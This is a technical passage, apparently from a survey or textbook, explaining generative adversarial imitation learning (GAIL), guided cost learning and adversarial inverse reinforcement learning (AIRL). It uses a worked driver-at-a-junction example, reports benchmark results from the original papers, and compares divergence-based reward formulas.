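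In optimisation theory, each constraint in such a problem has a *dual variable*, a weight set so that the best solution satisfies the constraint. Here the dual variables are the rewards. At the driver's junction, an agent that maximises only entropy takes each road half the time. For it to take the main road 80% of the time, as the driver does, the main road's reward must be 1.39 higher than the back road's. This is the same value of theta that maximum likelihood found for the junction.

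Ho and Ermon use this to explain why the older algorithms were slow. An algorithm like that of Ziebart and colleagues chooses a reward function, finds the best policy for it, and then adjusts the reward function. This technique, called dual ascent, works well when finding the best policy takes little computation, which is not the case in IRL.

Exact matching is not useful with real data, because a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most of what the expert might do. It also imposes one constraint for every state-action pair, which is far too many in a large environment.

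Abbeel and Ng's linear rewards correspond to another choice of psi, which is zero for weighted sums of the chosen features (with weights of limited size) and infinite for all other rewards. With this choice, psi* is the distance between the learner's feature totals and the expert's. Ho had already used such rewards to train neural-network policies in environments with hundreds of observed variables. But if no weighted sum of the features explains the expert's behaviour, the learner can match every total and still behave differently from the expert. Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that would allow almost any reward function and still work with a short log of the expert's behaviour.

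### How the regulariser becomes a classifier

The penalty they chose is

psi_GA(r) = average over expert samples of [ r - log(1 - exp(-r)) ]

if r is positive everywhere, and infinite otherwise. To see what it does, write r as -log(1 - D), where D lies between 0 and 1. Every positive reward corresponds to exactly one such D. Since exp(-r) equals 1 - D, the penalty on an expert sample is -log(1 - D) - log D. Putting this into the definition of psi* gives the maximum over D of

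average over expert samples of [ -log(1 - D) ] + average over learner samples of log(1 - D) - average over expert samples of [ -log(1 - D) - log D ]

The two copies of -log(1 - D) on the expert's side cancel, leaving

average over expert samples of log D + average over learner samples of log(1 - D)

This is V(D), the objective for training a discriminator to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Searching for the reward that most favours the expert under this penalty is therefore the same as training the discriminator.

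The penalty also stops the rewards from growing without limit. Raising the reward of an expert sample from 1 to 2 adds 0.31 to that sample's contribution, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. Because the penalty is an average over the demonstrations, it adapts to whichever ones the learner has, unlike a fixed list of features.

With the best possible discriminator, V is the Jensen-Shannon divergence times two, minus log 4. GAIL's learner therefore minimises, up to that constant,

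2 × JS(rho_pi, rho_E) - lambda × H(pi)

where lambda, zero or more, sets the weight of the entropy term. With lambda at zero, the ideal solution is an exact copy of the expert. Other classification losses lead to other divergences in the same way.

### The training loop

The algorithm looks for the saddle point by taking turns:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
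2. Take one gradient step that raises V(D) on these pairs and the expert's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward -log(1 - D(s,a)), and take one reinforcement learning step to improve the policy.
4. Go back to step 1.

An image generator can follow the discriminator's gradient back through its own output. An imitation learner can't, because its actions reach the discriminator's inputs partly through dynamics that it doesn't know. It uses a policy gradient instead:

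average over the learner's pairs of [ gradient of log pi(a|s) × Q(s,a) ] + lambda × gradient of H(pi)

Here Q(s,a) is the discounted sum of rewards from the pair (s,a) onwards. An action becomes more probable if high rewards follow it, even many steps later. With this signal, which behavioural cloning lacks, a wrong turn that looks harmless at the junction loses probability if it leads to streets where the expert never drives.

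*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* treats the policy update as a step that any reinforcement learning method can perform. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one step.

The junction shows why small steps matter. When the learner takes each road half the time, the best discriminator gives a reward of 0.96 for the main road and 0.34 for the back road. A learner that fully maximized this reward would take the main road every evening. The back road would then appear only in the expert's log, so the next discriminator would output 1 for it, its reward would be infinite, and the learner would switch to it every evening. A learner that changes a little at a time gets new rewards before it overshoots far, and it can settle at taking the main road 80% of the time.

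This avoids most of the computation in the older loop, but the guarantee is weaker. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that their image-generating version converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and small updates directly change the generator's distribution. In practice, the updates change a network's weights, and the proof does not cover that case.

### The control experiments of 2016

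Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small, classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo. The hardest was Humanoid, a running figure with 17 controls and 376 numbers describing its state. The experts were policies that TRPO had trained on each task's true reward, which the imitators never received. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs.

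Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two methods that use linear rewards: feature matching in the style of Abbeel and Ng, and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning, which concentrates on whichever feature the learner does worst on. All the policies were networks of the same size, and the two linear methods had as much interaction with the environment as GAIL. The table below gives average scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0% and the expert gets 100%.

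| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | -4% | 21% | 27% | 101% |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 84% | 17% | 24% | 108% |
| Hopper | 4 | 1% | 100% | 86% | 101% |
| Hopper | 25 | 95% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Walker | 4 | 0% | 54% | 74% | 73% |
| Walker | 25 | 24% | 65% | 70% | 102% |
| Ant | 4 | 39% | -46% | -132% | 76% |
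| Ant | 25 | 77% | -118% | -74% | 98% |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13% | 53% | 53% | 107% |
| Humanoid | 240 | 59% | 54% | 53% | 108% |

GAIL never fell below 72% on these five tasks, even at the dataset sizes the table omits. Its advantage was largest when demonstrations were scarce. The linear methods did very well on Hopper and worse than random on Ant, which fits the theory that they depend on having the right features. On the classic tasks, GAIL and feature matching both often came close to the expert.

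By contrast, behavioural cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, a task with only two controls. With four demonstrations, behavioural cloning reached 82% while GAIL did worse than a random policy. An entropy weight of 0.001 raised GAIL to 28%. With 18 demonstrations, both methods came close to the expert.

GAIL needed few demonstrations but a great deal of interaction with the environment. In the four-demonstration HalfCheetah test, it learned from about 200 expert state-action pairs and 25 million of its own. For Humanoid, it collected 75 million. Ho and Ermon reported that this was about as much interaction as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. To reduce it, they suggested starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning. They also noted that GAIL has to discover the expert's actions by trial, whereas a DAgger learner can ask the expert.

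The size of GAIL's advantage is uncertain. Only the averages for Reacher and the three classic tasks cover several training runs. On Walker, behavioural cloning reached 89% with 11 demonstrations and 24% with 25, so luck in a single run may account for some of the differences. GAIL's reward formula also helps on some tasks whatever the discriminator has learned. Since -log(1 - D) is always positive, an agent earns more reward by keeping the episode going, for instance by staying upright when a fall would end it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) argues that reinforcement learning can often solve a task with any strictly positive reward.

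Another group also found that GAIL imitates well. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) gave it 50 demonstrations per task and averaged its scores over five runs. On the same scale, those scores come to 89% on an ant task, 90% on a pendulum and 99% on a simulated swimmer.

### What is left in the discriminator

Once the learner matches the driver, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for both roads, and each road earns a reward of 0.69. Suppose we train another learner on the log of a second driver, who prefers the back road and takes it on 80% of evenings. When that learner matches her, its discriminator also outputs 0.5 for both roads, so the two finished discriminators are identical even though the drivers have opposite preferences.

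The same happens in any task where an unrestricted discriminator is trained against a perfect imitator. Fu and colleagues call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason. Kang (2026) adds in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that recovering the expert's reward from the density ratio requires further assumptions.

The entropy term explains the apparent conflict between this and the duality result, in which the rewards at the solution are the incentives that keep the learner matching the expert's behaviour. The learner needs such incentives only if it has some reason to depart from the expert, and in the duality result the reason is that it gains from acting at random. Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight, lambda, to zero on every task except Reacher, so on the other tasks the learner doesn't gain from acting at random and doesn't need the incentives.

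With lambda at 1, the learner at the junction would settle on taking the main road 61% of the time instead of 80%, and the main road would keep a reward advantage of 0.43. With lambda at 0.001, the learner would come very close to 80%, and the advantage would shrink to 0.0014. In both cases, the advantage is lambda times the log of the learner's odds of taking the main road. A researcher who divided the advantage by lambda would learn only how often the learner takes each road, which she can see by watching it.

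Another idea is to recover the reward by fitting a value function Q to the finished learner and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q. Kang explains that matching the expert does not make this work, because equal occupancy measures constrain Q's errors only on average over the visited pairs. If Q is too high by 1 on the main road and too low by 4 on the back road, the errors average to zero over the driver's 80/20 split between the roads, but the reward calculated from Q is wrong on both.

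In practice, training stops before the discriminator is perfectly flat, and the remaining differences in its scores can be misleading. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) describes an experiment that saved GAIL's discriminator every five iterations. The researchers also trained a separate policy on the true reward and kept its data from every stage, from clumsy to skilled. The discriminator from the end of GAIL's training gave *higher* rewards to the clumsy data than to the skilled data. Early discriminators were better at distinguishing clumsy behaviour from the expert's, probably because a late discriminator is no longer trained on clumsy behaviour from its own learner, so nothing keeps those scores low. The researchers rescaled each discriminator's rewards to between 0 and 1, which can make a small reversal look large, but a new learner trained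 on such a reward would still be pushed in the wrong direction.

The preference disappears because GAIL's discriminator depends on the learner's behaviour as well as the expert's. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed that a discriminator can contain a cost function instead if it takes the learner's probabilities as an input.

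### How far a perfect copy can go

GAIL still meets its own standard. Ho and Ermon set out to reproduce behaviour, and a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure earns the same return as the expert. Someone who wants a robot to walk like the demonstrator on the same floor doesn't need to recover the reward.

The guarantee applies to the environment where the learner trained. Fu and colleagues took a GAIL policy that controlled a four-legged ant almost as well as its expert, then shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs. The policy scored -58.8 and did not move forward, while an agent trained on the true reward with the same damaged body scored 315.5. The comparison is uneven because only the second agent had practised with the new body. But more practice with GAIL would have meant trying to copy the movements of an ant with four good legs. Similarly, if the driver's bridge closes,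 a learner that retrains on her old log is rewarded for being on the roads she used to take, whether or not they still lead home.

Even if the environment doesn't change, a learner that comes close to the expert on average can differ in rare, high-loss cases. In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) studied the average loss over the worst few per cent of trajectories. They showed that this can differ widely between learner and expert even when a related distance between their occupancy measures is small. Suppose a driver loses 30 points on an ordinary trip and 1,000 on a trip with a crash. A learner that drives exactly like the expert except for one crash in a thousand trips loses about 1 extra point per trip on average, but 97 extra points per trip over the worst 1% of trips. The discriminator has very few samples of crashes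 to learn from.

A perfect copy also includes the expert's mistakes. If the driver prefers the main road but misses the turn on one evening in twenty, GAIL's ideal learner misses it equally often. A learner that never missed the turn would earn a lower reward on the main road until it started missing it. GAIL's scores above 100% do not contradict this, because a learner that outscores the expert has not matched her occupancy measure. Someone who wants a machine to learn her values would not want it to copy the missed turns, but an occupancy measure counts them the same way as the turns she meant to take.

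## Reading a reward out of the discriminator: from GAN-GCL to AIRL, 2016 to 2018

GAIL's discriminator does not recover the driver's preference because its output depends on both her policy and the learner's. The researcher already knows the learner's policy, since its network gives the probability of any action. Subtracting that policy's contribution from the discriminator's logit leaves a quantity that depends only on the expert. The idea came from an attempt to reduce the computation maximum entropy IRL requires, and by 2018 it had produced rewards that still worked after the environment changed.

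### Guided cost learning

The expensive part of maximum entropy IRL is Z, the sum of exp(reward) over every possible route. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated it from routes the learner had tried. If the learner takes each route with probability q(route), then

Z = average over the learner's routes of exp(reward of the route) / q(route)

Dividing by q, a technique called importance sampling, corrects for the learner taking some routes more often than others. At the driver's junction, with a reward of 1.39 for the main road and 0 for the back road, the exponentials are 4 and 1, so Z is 5. A learner that takes each road half the time gets 4/0.5 = 8 from a main-road sample and 1/0.5 = 2 from a back-road sample, which average to 5. A learner that takes the main road 99% of the time gets 4.04 from almost every sample and 100 from a rare one, so a short log usually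 gives too low an estimate. A learner that takes the main road 80% of the time gets 5 from every sample.

The best sampler is therefore a policy that already behaves as the current reward predicts, which is also the policy that IRL needs in the end. Earlier sample-based methods drew all their samples from one fixed distribution. Guided cost learning instead improves the policy a little after each reward update and uses the new samples for the next update, so the reward updates happen within a single run of policy learning.

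Finn and her co-authors represented the cost (the reward with its sign reversed) as a neural network that took the robot's state as input instead of hand-designed features. A network this flexible can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, so they added two penalties. One discourages sudden changes in cost along a trajectory. The other discourages costs that don't fall steadily during a demonstration, on the assumption that the demonstrator makes steady progress towards a goal.

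They tested the method on a PR2 robot that had to place a plate in a dish rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. For each task, a person guided the robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations. When the researchers wrote a cost function for the plate task by hand, the robot moved fast enough to crack a plate. With guided cost learning, the robot placed the plate every time, and new policies trained on the learned cost also succeeded when the target slot moved. A baseline method with a fixed sampling distribution never succeeded.

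In the pouring task, by contrast, the robot succeeded on 84.7% of attempts when the researchers moved the target cup and kept updating the cost while training the policy, but on 34% when they froze the finished cost and trained a new policy on it. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex skills the learned costs tended to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they pointed out that a user could keep the policy and discard the cost. That works if the user only wants a robot that can pour almonds, but someone who wants the demonstrator's objective would need to keep the cost, which generalised badly.

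### Putting the learner's probability inside the classifier

Later in 2016, Finn and colleagues showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to training a generative adversarial network with a particular kind of discriminator. In the notation that later papers use, it is

D(route) = exp f(route) / ( exp f(route) + pi(route) )

Here f is a learned function, and pi(route) is the probability of the learner's actions along the route, which the researcher computes from the policy. The probabilities of each next state are the same for expert and learner, so they cancel and don't need to be known. The logit of this D is f(route) - log pi(route), so the only change to an ordinary classifier's code is to subtract log pi before the final sigmoid.

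The optimal logit is the log of the expert's probability minus the log of the learner's. Setting the two expressions equal, the learner's terms cancel:

f(route) = log p_E(route)

At the junction a route is a single turn. The table gives the optimal logits for the same four learners as in the first section, and adds back the log of the learner's own probability:

| Learner's share of A and B | Logit for A | plus log pi(A) | = f(A) | Logit for B | plus log pi(B) | = f(B) |
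|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.47 | -0.69 | -0.22 | -0.92 | -0.69 | -1.61 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.13 | -0.36 | -0.22 | -0.41 | -1.20 | -1.61 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | -0.22 | -0.22 | 0 | -1.61 | -1.61 |
| 90% and 10% | -0.12 | -0.11 | -0.22 | 0.69 | -2.30 | -1.61 |

(The sums use unrounded values.) The logits change with the learner, but f doesn't. In every row f(A) - f(B) is log 4, or 1.39, the same reward difference that maximum likelihood found for this driver. At the end of training, f still records her preference for the main road, which GAIL's flat discriminator loses.

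Whether 1.39 is the driver's actual reward difference depends on how random the model assumes her choices are. The model assumes she maximises reward plus entropy, with a weight of one on the entropy. With a weight of one half, a difference of 0.69 would produce the same 80/20 split, and with a weight of two it would take 2.77. Her choices at this junction fit all three equally well.

The proof that the two algorithms coincide has three parts. First, the constant Z that minimises the classifier's loss is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning. Second, with that Z, the gradient of the classifier's loss equals the gradient of the IRL objective. Third, if the learner's reward is log D - log(1 - D), it equals f - log pi, so maximising it on average means maximising reward plus entropy. GAIL's discriminator isn't given the learner's probabilities, so, according to Finn and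 colleagues, the cost remains implicit in the discriminator and cannot be recovered.

### From whole routes to single steps

Finn and colleagues presented the equivalence as theory and reported no experiments with it. Fu and colleagues built what they believed to be the first implementation, which they called GAN-GCL, but it learned poorly. They blamed high variance and overfitting, which both come from treating a whole trajectory as one example.

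The probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps, so small variations add up in the logarithm. Suppose the log-probability of each action typically varies by 0.5 around its mean. Over 100 independent steps, the total typically varies by about 5, and exp(5) is about 150, so two ordinary trajectories can differ in probability by a factor of 150. The discriminator also gets very few examples, because each demonstration provides only one expert trajectory. With fifty demonstrations, a neural network can learn to recognise the fifty trajectories without learning what they have in common.

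Fu and colleagues therefore classified one step at a time:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + pi(a|s) )

When the learner's policy matches the expert's, the best D is 0.5 everywhere. That requires exp f(s,a) to equal pi(a|s), which by then is also the expert's policy, so

f(s,a) = log pi_E(a|s)

In the maximum causal entropy model, the log-probability of an action is its soft advantage, Q - V. The discriminator has therefore learned how good each action is compared with the expert's other options in that state. This is the simplest form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). The learner's reward is again f - log pi, and over a whole trajectory these rewards sum to the return under f plus the entropy term.

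The imitation tests on which Fu and colleagues had found that GAIL does well also included GAN-GCL and AIRL, whose reward could depend on both state and action. On the same scale, from a random policy (0%) to the expert (100%), the average scores were:

| Task | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 83% | 90% | 95% |
| Ant | 35% | 89% | 82% |
| Swimmer | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| Half-Cheetah | 11% | 94% | 101% |

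AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL while also learning a reward, which counts against Ho and Ermon's worry that inferring a reward is needlessly indirect. Fu and colleagues compared these imitation tasks to testing on the training set, because nothing changed between learning and testing.

### What f picks up along the way

The identity f = log pi_E holds only at the end of training. Before then, f also absorbs the state term of the density ratio. Write d_E(s) and d_L(s) for how often the expert and the learner visit state s. Since the optimal logit is both the log density ratio and f - log pi_L, it follows that

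f(s,a) = log pi_E(a|s) + log( d_E(s) / d_L(s) )

If the driver passes the station three times as often as the learner does, f is too high by log 3, or 1.10, for every action at the station. Comparisons between two turns at the station are still correct. But if f is used to judge whether the station is a better place to be than the bridge, the result depends partly on how far the learner's training has got. Whole-trajectory discriminators don't have this problem, because the driver's and the learner's trajectories start from the same distribution and follow the same dynamics.

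Uchibe and Doya (2020), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, dealt with the state term by estimating it separately. Their method, entropy-regularized imitation learning (ERIL), trains one discriminator on states alone, whose logit estimates log(d_E/d_L). A discriminator on whole steps then has the logit

logit of the state discriminator + f - log pi

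apart from constants that set how much randomness the model assumes. Because the state discriminator already accounts for the difference in where the two agents go, f no longer has to. AIRL is the special case in which the state discriminator's logit is fixed at zero.

Removing the state discriminator made no significant difference in a simulated ant task. Uchibe and Doya suggested that the expert and learner had started from such similar positions that the ratio was close to one. To test a case where the ratio should matter, they used a robot arm that had to reach a metal can past two coloured blocks. A motion planner supplied demonstrations from three starting poses, and the learner practised from those three and two others. ERIL reached the best final performance, but without the state discriminator it matched AIRL. The averages cover only three experiments, but they are consistent with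 the formula, which predicts the largest error in states that one agent visits and the other doesn't.

### Potential shaping, and why an advantage does not transfer

Even after perfect convergence, f is an advantage, and an advantage is a poor description of what the expert wants. The reason is an ambiguity that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Phi of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

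r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + gamma × Phi(s') - Phi(s)

where s' is the next state. The optimal policy stays the same. Suppose Phi is 10 on the bridge and 0 everywhere else, and gamma is 0.9. A driver who moves onto the bridge at step 4 gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, which discounting reduces to 9 × 0.9^4 = 5.90. When she leaves at step 5 she loses 10, which discounting reduces to 10 × 0.9^5 = 5.90. The bonus and the charge cancel, so a detour over the bridge earns nothing. On any trip that ends where Phi is zero, all that remains is -Phi(start), which doesn't depend on how she drives.

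Designers use such potentials to speed up learning, for example by rewarding progress towards a goal. In IRL they are a nuisance, because demonstrations from one environment look the same whichever potential the reward contains. The advantage is an example:

Q(s,a) - V(s) = r(s,a) + gamma × average V(next state) - V(s)

The advantage is the true reward shaped with Phi = V. In the original environment it leads to the same behaviour as the true reward, but its V(next state) term is based on the state the action led to during training. If the action later leads somewhere else, the advantage still scores the action by the old next state.

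A very small environment shows the failure. From a state S, action L leads to G and action R leads to P. The agent gets a reward of 1 in G and 0 in P and S, and from both G and P the only move is to a common end. With gamma at 0.9, Q is 0.9 higher for L than for R, so an expert who follows the model picks L with probability exp(0.9)/(exp(0.9) + 1), or 71%. At convergence,

f(S,L) = log 0.71 = -0.34

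f(S,R) = log 0.29 = -1.24

G and P each have only one action, which has probability 1, so f is 0 in both. The learned reward places the whole preference on the choice in S and none on G, the place the expert wanted to reach.

If the actions' effects are swapped, so that L leads to P and R leads to G, an agent trained on f in the new environment still values L 0.9 more than R. It picks L and ends up in P 71% of the time, while an agent with the expert's own reward would pick R 71% of the time.

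### AIRL's decomposition

Fu and colleagues handled this by splitting f into a part meant to hold the reward and a part meant to hold the shaping:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + gamma × h(s') - h(s)

Both g and h are learned functions, and the training loop is unchanged. If every action has a single outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage has exactly this form, r(s) + gamma × V(s') - V(s). Ideally, g converges to r and h to V. The researcher then keeps g and discards h.

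In the small environment, the decomposition has to satisfy four equations, one for each possible move:

- S to G: g(S) + 0.9 h(G) - h(S) = -0.34
- S to P: g(S) + 0.9 h(P) - h(S) = -1.24
- G to the end: g(G) + 0.9 h(end) - h(G) = 0
- P to the end: g(P) + 0.9 h(end) - h(P) = 0

Subtracting the equation for S to P from the one for S to G gives 0.9 × (h(G) - h(P)) = 0.9, so h(G) is 1 higher than h(P). Subtracting the equation for P from the one for G shows that g(G) is also 1 higher than g(P), which is the true difference. An agent trained on g after the swap chooses R, which leads to G, on 71% of its trips.

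The equations do not determine the reward of S, however. If someone adds 5 to both g(S) and h(S), all four equations still hold, because h(S) appears only alongside g(S). The expert passed through S exactly once on every trip, whatever it chose, so its behaviour carries no information about how good S is. This does no harm until the environment changes so that the reward of S affects the agent's choices. For example, if a new version lets the agent wait in S for as long as it likes, and training happened to leave g(S) at 5, the agent would wait there and never go to G.

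### The two theorems

Fu and colleagues define this goal in Definition 5.1 of their paper. A learned reward is *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. The state-action reward above fails this test when the set contains both the original and the swapped dynamics.

They also define when states are comparable. Two states are *linked* if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The dynamics satisfy the *decomposability condition* if all states are linked. G and P are linked through S, which is why the equations recovered their difference. S is linked to neither. All states are linked if the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay put in any state. The expert can then show how much it likes S by waiting there or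 leaving.

Theorem 5.1 covers a true reward that depends only on the state, in an environment that satisfies the condition. If IRL finds a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy there, that reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The proof is short. Two rewards with the same policy have soft Q-values that differ only by some function of the state, k(s). Putting this into the equation for Q shows that the learned reward differs from the true one by

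gamma × average k(next state) - k(s)

and this has to hold for every action in s. The two rewards are functions of the state, so their difference can't depend on the action, and neither can the average of k over next states. When each action has one outcome, every state that s can lead to must therefore have the same k. The links spread this equality through the whole environment, so k is a constant, and the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. Adding the same number to every state changes nothing as long as the agent can't affect how long the task lasts.

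The argument has a gap when outcomes are random, because equal averages don't imply equal values. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both replace links with a condition on the rank of the transition matrix.

Theorem 5.2 is the converse, that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove it with a loop. From state S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The agent then returns to S, gaining a point if it comes from A and losing one if it comes from B. A reward that instead gives +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b produces the same optimal behaviour. If the dynamics change so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent with that reward still chooses a and loses a point on every round under the true reward.

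The theorem as written also excludes rewards that depend on the next state, which is too strong. The 1999 result holds for any dynamics, so a shaping term calculated from the state the agent actually reaches never changes the optimal policy. The loop example works because its reward is attached to the action. The distinction matters little for AIRL, since users normally keep only g. The manual page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, from the open-source library imitation, gives the reward without shaping as the one to use after training.

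### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small, randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where acting in one particular state earned a reward of 1. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When it could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, as the theory predicts. They then drew new dynamics at random and trained new policies on the learned rewards. Policies trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

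Two harder tests followed. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, going left around a wall during training and right around it during testing. The other was the ant test that GAIL's policy had failed, with the two front legs shrunk and disabled. Each learned reward trained a new policy in the changed environment. The exception was GAIL, whose finished policy went in without retraining. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

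| What carried over | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | -40.2 | -44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | -41.8 | -43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | -31.2 | -41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | -8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy | -29.9 | -58.8 |
| True reward | -8.5 | 315.5 |

The two AIRL rows are the most informative comparison because they differ only in what the reward could depend on, and in both the agent trained in the changed environment. With the state-action reward, the point mass kept trying the old path, which was now blocked, and the ant failed to move forward. With the state-only reward, the point mass did almost as well as with the true reward, and the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs. No demonstration contained that gait, and copying the expert's behaviour could not have produced it, so AIRL had recovered something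 closer to an objective.

It is less clear how close the learned reward is to the true one. With the same damaged body, the ant trained on the learned reward scored 41% of what the true reward achieved, so a good deal of the objective was missing or hard to optimise. The GAN-GCL results also show that restricting the reward to states doesn't help if the discriminator learns badly. In the continuous tasks, AIRL's g was a linear function of the state, whereas GAN-GCL used a two-layer network, so some of the gap between the methods may come from AIRL's simpler reward.

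A discriminator from late in training gives misleading scores to clumsy behaviour. To counter this, the researchers kept the learner's samples from the previous 20 rounds as examples of non-expert behaviour, which they said reduced the problem somewhat.

Restricting the reward to depend only on state lowered performance when the environment stayed the same. On the four imitation tasks, state-only AIRL reached 91% on Pendulum, 73% on Ant, 97% on Swimmer and 67% on Half-Cheetah, where the unrestricted version reached 101%. A researcher who only wants imitation has no reason to restrict the reward this way.

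### What the recovery depends on

For g to equal the true reward plus a constant, several things have to hold together:

- the true reward depends only on the state;
- each action has a single, certain outcome;
- all states are linked;
- the expert chooses at random in the way the maximum causal entropy model assumes, with a discount factor that the researcher knows;
- training reaches the point where the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

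econirl's *AIRL*, a documentation page for a software package that applies IRL to economic choices, describes the method's claim to recover rewards as "narrow". It reports a test built to meet the conditions on the reward and the links, with 16 states, four actions and 24,000 observations. The learned action probabilities were almost exactly right, and the normalised error in the reward was about 10%. The test also supplied the transition probabilities, which a robot in a new building wouldn't have.

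Requiring a state-only reward rules out many ordinary preferences. If the driver dislikes left turns, the penalty depends on her action, but g(junction) is the same whichever way she turns. Letting g depend on the action as well brings back the shaping problem. A designer can sometimes avoid this by recording the last turn as part of the state, but only after realizing that left turns might matter to the driver.

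Chance outcomes cause a different difficulty. Suppose that from S, action L usually leads to G but sometimes to P, and action R does the reverse. Either action can then produce a move from S to G. The decomposition gives that move a single value of f, but log pi_E has one value for L and another for R. No choice of g and h fits both, so f cannot reach the optimum that the proof starts from. Fu and colleagues treat f in such environments as a noisy, single-sample estimate of the advantage.

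An incorrect discount factor distorts the learned reward without worsening the fit to the expert's choices. In the small environment, a researcher who assumed 0.5 instead of 0.9 would solve 0.5 × (h(G) - h(P)) = 0.9 and conclude that G is worth 1.8 more than P.

If training stops early, the state term stays in f and g can absorb it, so a reward that looks stable may still partly reflect the learner.

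The expert also has to make some mistakes. If it always picked L, log pi_E(R) would be minus infinity, and a real discriminator would output some large number that depended more on its training time and network size than on the expert's preferences. The imitation manual stresses that the expert policy must be stochastic. Mistakes that lose more reward also have to be correspondingly rarer.

People don't reliably err in this way. Uchibe and Doya asked seven people to balance a long pole and a short one by moving its base, and treated every recording as an expert demonstration, even those of people who never managed it. For the best performer, a model fitted to the short-pole movements also predicted the long-pole movements, which suggested one reward function for both. For another subject, who did poorly with the short pole, a model fitted to their short-pole movements did not predict the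 long-pole ones, and Uchibe and Doya suggested that this person had used different reward functions for the two poles. But the recordings would look much the same if the subject had wanted both poles upright and lacked the skill to balance the short one.

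## Choosing the divergence, the reward formula and the data, 2018 to 2026

GAIL rewards the learner with -log(1 - D), where D is the discriminator's output, and AIRL uses log D - log(1 - D). Other implementations use log D. From 2018 onwards, several groups worked out what these formulas do. Chirra and colleagues distinguish two steps, estimating the density ratio u(x) = p_E(x)/p_L(x) and turning it into a reward. Either step can go wrong without the other. The optimal logit is log u(x).

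### What each formula minimises

An *f-divergence* measures the gap between expert and learner as

D_f = sum over x of p_L(x) × f(u(x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. With f(u) = -log u, this is KL(learner || expert), usually called the *reverse* KL divergence. With f(u) = u log u, it is the *forward* one, KL(expert || learner). A third choice of f gives twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

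Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, presented f-MAX, an algorithm that handles the whole family. Suppose the learner visits x slightly more often. Then p_L(x) rises, u(x) falls, and D_f changes at the rate f(u) - u × f'(u). The reward in f-MAX is that rate with its sign reversed:

reward(x) = u × f'(u) - f(u)

If the learner holds the rewards fixed and takes a small policy step that raises its average reward, it moves down the gradient of D_f.

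For the reverse KL, f'(u) is -1/u and the reward is log u - 1. The -1 makes no difference when all episodes have the same length, and log u equals log D - log(1 - D), so AIRL's reward formula minimises the reverse KL. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the reward is log(1 + u) minus a constant. Since 1 - D equals 1/(1 + u), log(1 + u) is GAIL's reward, -log(1 - D), which agrees with Ho and Ermon's derivation. For the forward KL, the reward is u itself.

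Ghasemipour and colleagues rejected that last reward. They observed that the average of u over the learner's own state-action pairs is always 1, and concluded that it gives the learner nothing to improve. Their replacement, FAIRL, uses -u log u, whose average over the learner's pairs equals minus the forward KL. The driver's junction lets us check both. The expert again takes the main road 80% of the time:

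| Reward formula | Main road, back road (learner at 50% and 50%) | Main road, back road (learner at 90% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| log u (AIRL) | 0.47, -0.92 | -0.12, 0.69 |
| -log(1 - D) (GAIL) | 0.96, 0.34 | 0.64, 1.10 |
| log D | -0.49, -1.25 | -0.75, -0.41 |
| u | 1.60, 0.40 | 0.89, 2.00 |
| -u log u (FAIRL) | -0.75, 0.37 | 0.10, -1.39 |

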